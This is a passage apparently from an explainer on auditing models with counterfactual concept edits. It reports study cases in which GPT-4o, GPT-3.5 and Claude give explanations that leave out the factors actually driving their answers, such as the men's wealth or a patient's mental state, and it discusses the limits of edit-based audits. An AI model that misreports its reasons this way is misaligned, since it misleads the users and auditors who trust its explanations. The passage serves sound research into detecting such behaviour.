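| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The brackets give 90% intervals, which overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Each column is based on only 30 questions, and all three models are now several generations old. The individual cases are more informative than the scores.

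In one question, a rich man checks an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and GPT-4o has to say which of them is incompetent. It almost always answered that it was impossible to tell. Its explanations always mentioned the men's actions, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. It had apparently refused to choose because the question mentioned wealth, but it gave the question's ambiguity as its reason.

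GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent after the researchers swapped the men's wealth, making him the rich one. Its explanations didn't mention wealth as a reason here either. Matton and colleagues point out that this hidden bias may be more harmful than a hidden safety measure, even though GPT-3.5 had the highest score.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

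### What edits can't settle

These experiments avoid most of the problems that correlated concepts cause in a regression, but they depend on the quality of the edits. An auditor can check for side effects by making an edit of similar size that doesn't change the concept, such as pasting a blank strip with the same shape as the ruler. If the strip changes the logit as much as the ruler does, the network may be responding to the pasting.

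An edit can also create an input that makes no sense. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, and ended up with clothes that were "frustratingly square". It is hard to see what we can learn about ordinary questions from a network's score for such a sentence. Similarly, if a clinic never photographs rulers next to regular borders, editing an image to combine them shows how the network would handle such photographs, but this may not matter much to the clinic.

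It isn't clear how to edit some concepts. Matton and colleagues only removed concepts from the medical questions, because they couldn't judge whether a slight change to a test result would be medically meaningful. The "effect of the vital signs" is therefore the effect of not reporting them, and a dangerous reading could have a very different effect from a normal one.

Changing one concept at a time can miss the effect of concepts that duplicate each other. Suppose a network adds 2 to its logit if a photograph shows a ruler, a surgical marking or both. In a photograph with both, erasing either one leaves the logit unchanged, but erasing both lowers it by 2. An auditor who erased only one at a time would conclude that the network ignores these artefacts. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at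 once.

Finally, the average effect may describe hardly any of the inputs. The bed-and-lamp network shows this with its ten photographs:

| Edit | Number of photographs | Average effect of a bed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bed where there is one | 2 | 0.5 |
| Add a bed where there is none | 8 | 0.125 |
| All photographs | 10 | 0.2 |

Reber and colleagues likewise find that removing an attribute can have a substantially different effect from adding it, so a single number for "the effect" can leave unclear whether the researcher added or removed the attribute.

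The effect is 1 in the two photographs with a lamp and 0 in the other eight, so no photograph has the average effect of 0.2. This also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A method that gives the correct average of 0.2 for every photograph has an average error of 0.32, while a method that gives beds an effect of 0 has an average error of 0.2. The error measures in CEBaB that take size into account would therefore score the second method better, even though its average is wrong.

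Edits reveal such variation because the auditor sees a separate effect for every photograph. The auditor can then regress those effects on the other concepts, which is much easier than searching hundreds of possible products of concepts for the right one. Here, the regression would give "lamp" a coefficient of 1. But nobody assigned the lamps at random, so this coefficient could reflect something else that tends to appear with lamps. To find out, the auditor would have to edit the lamps too.
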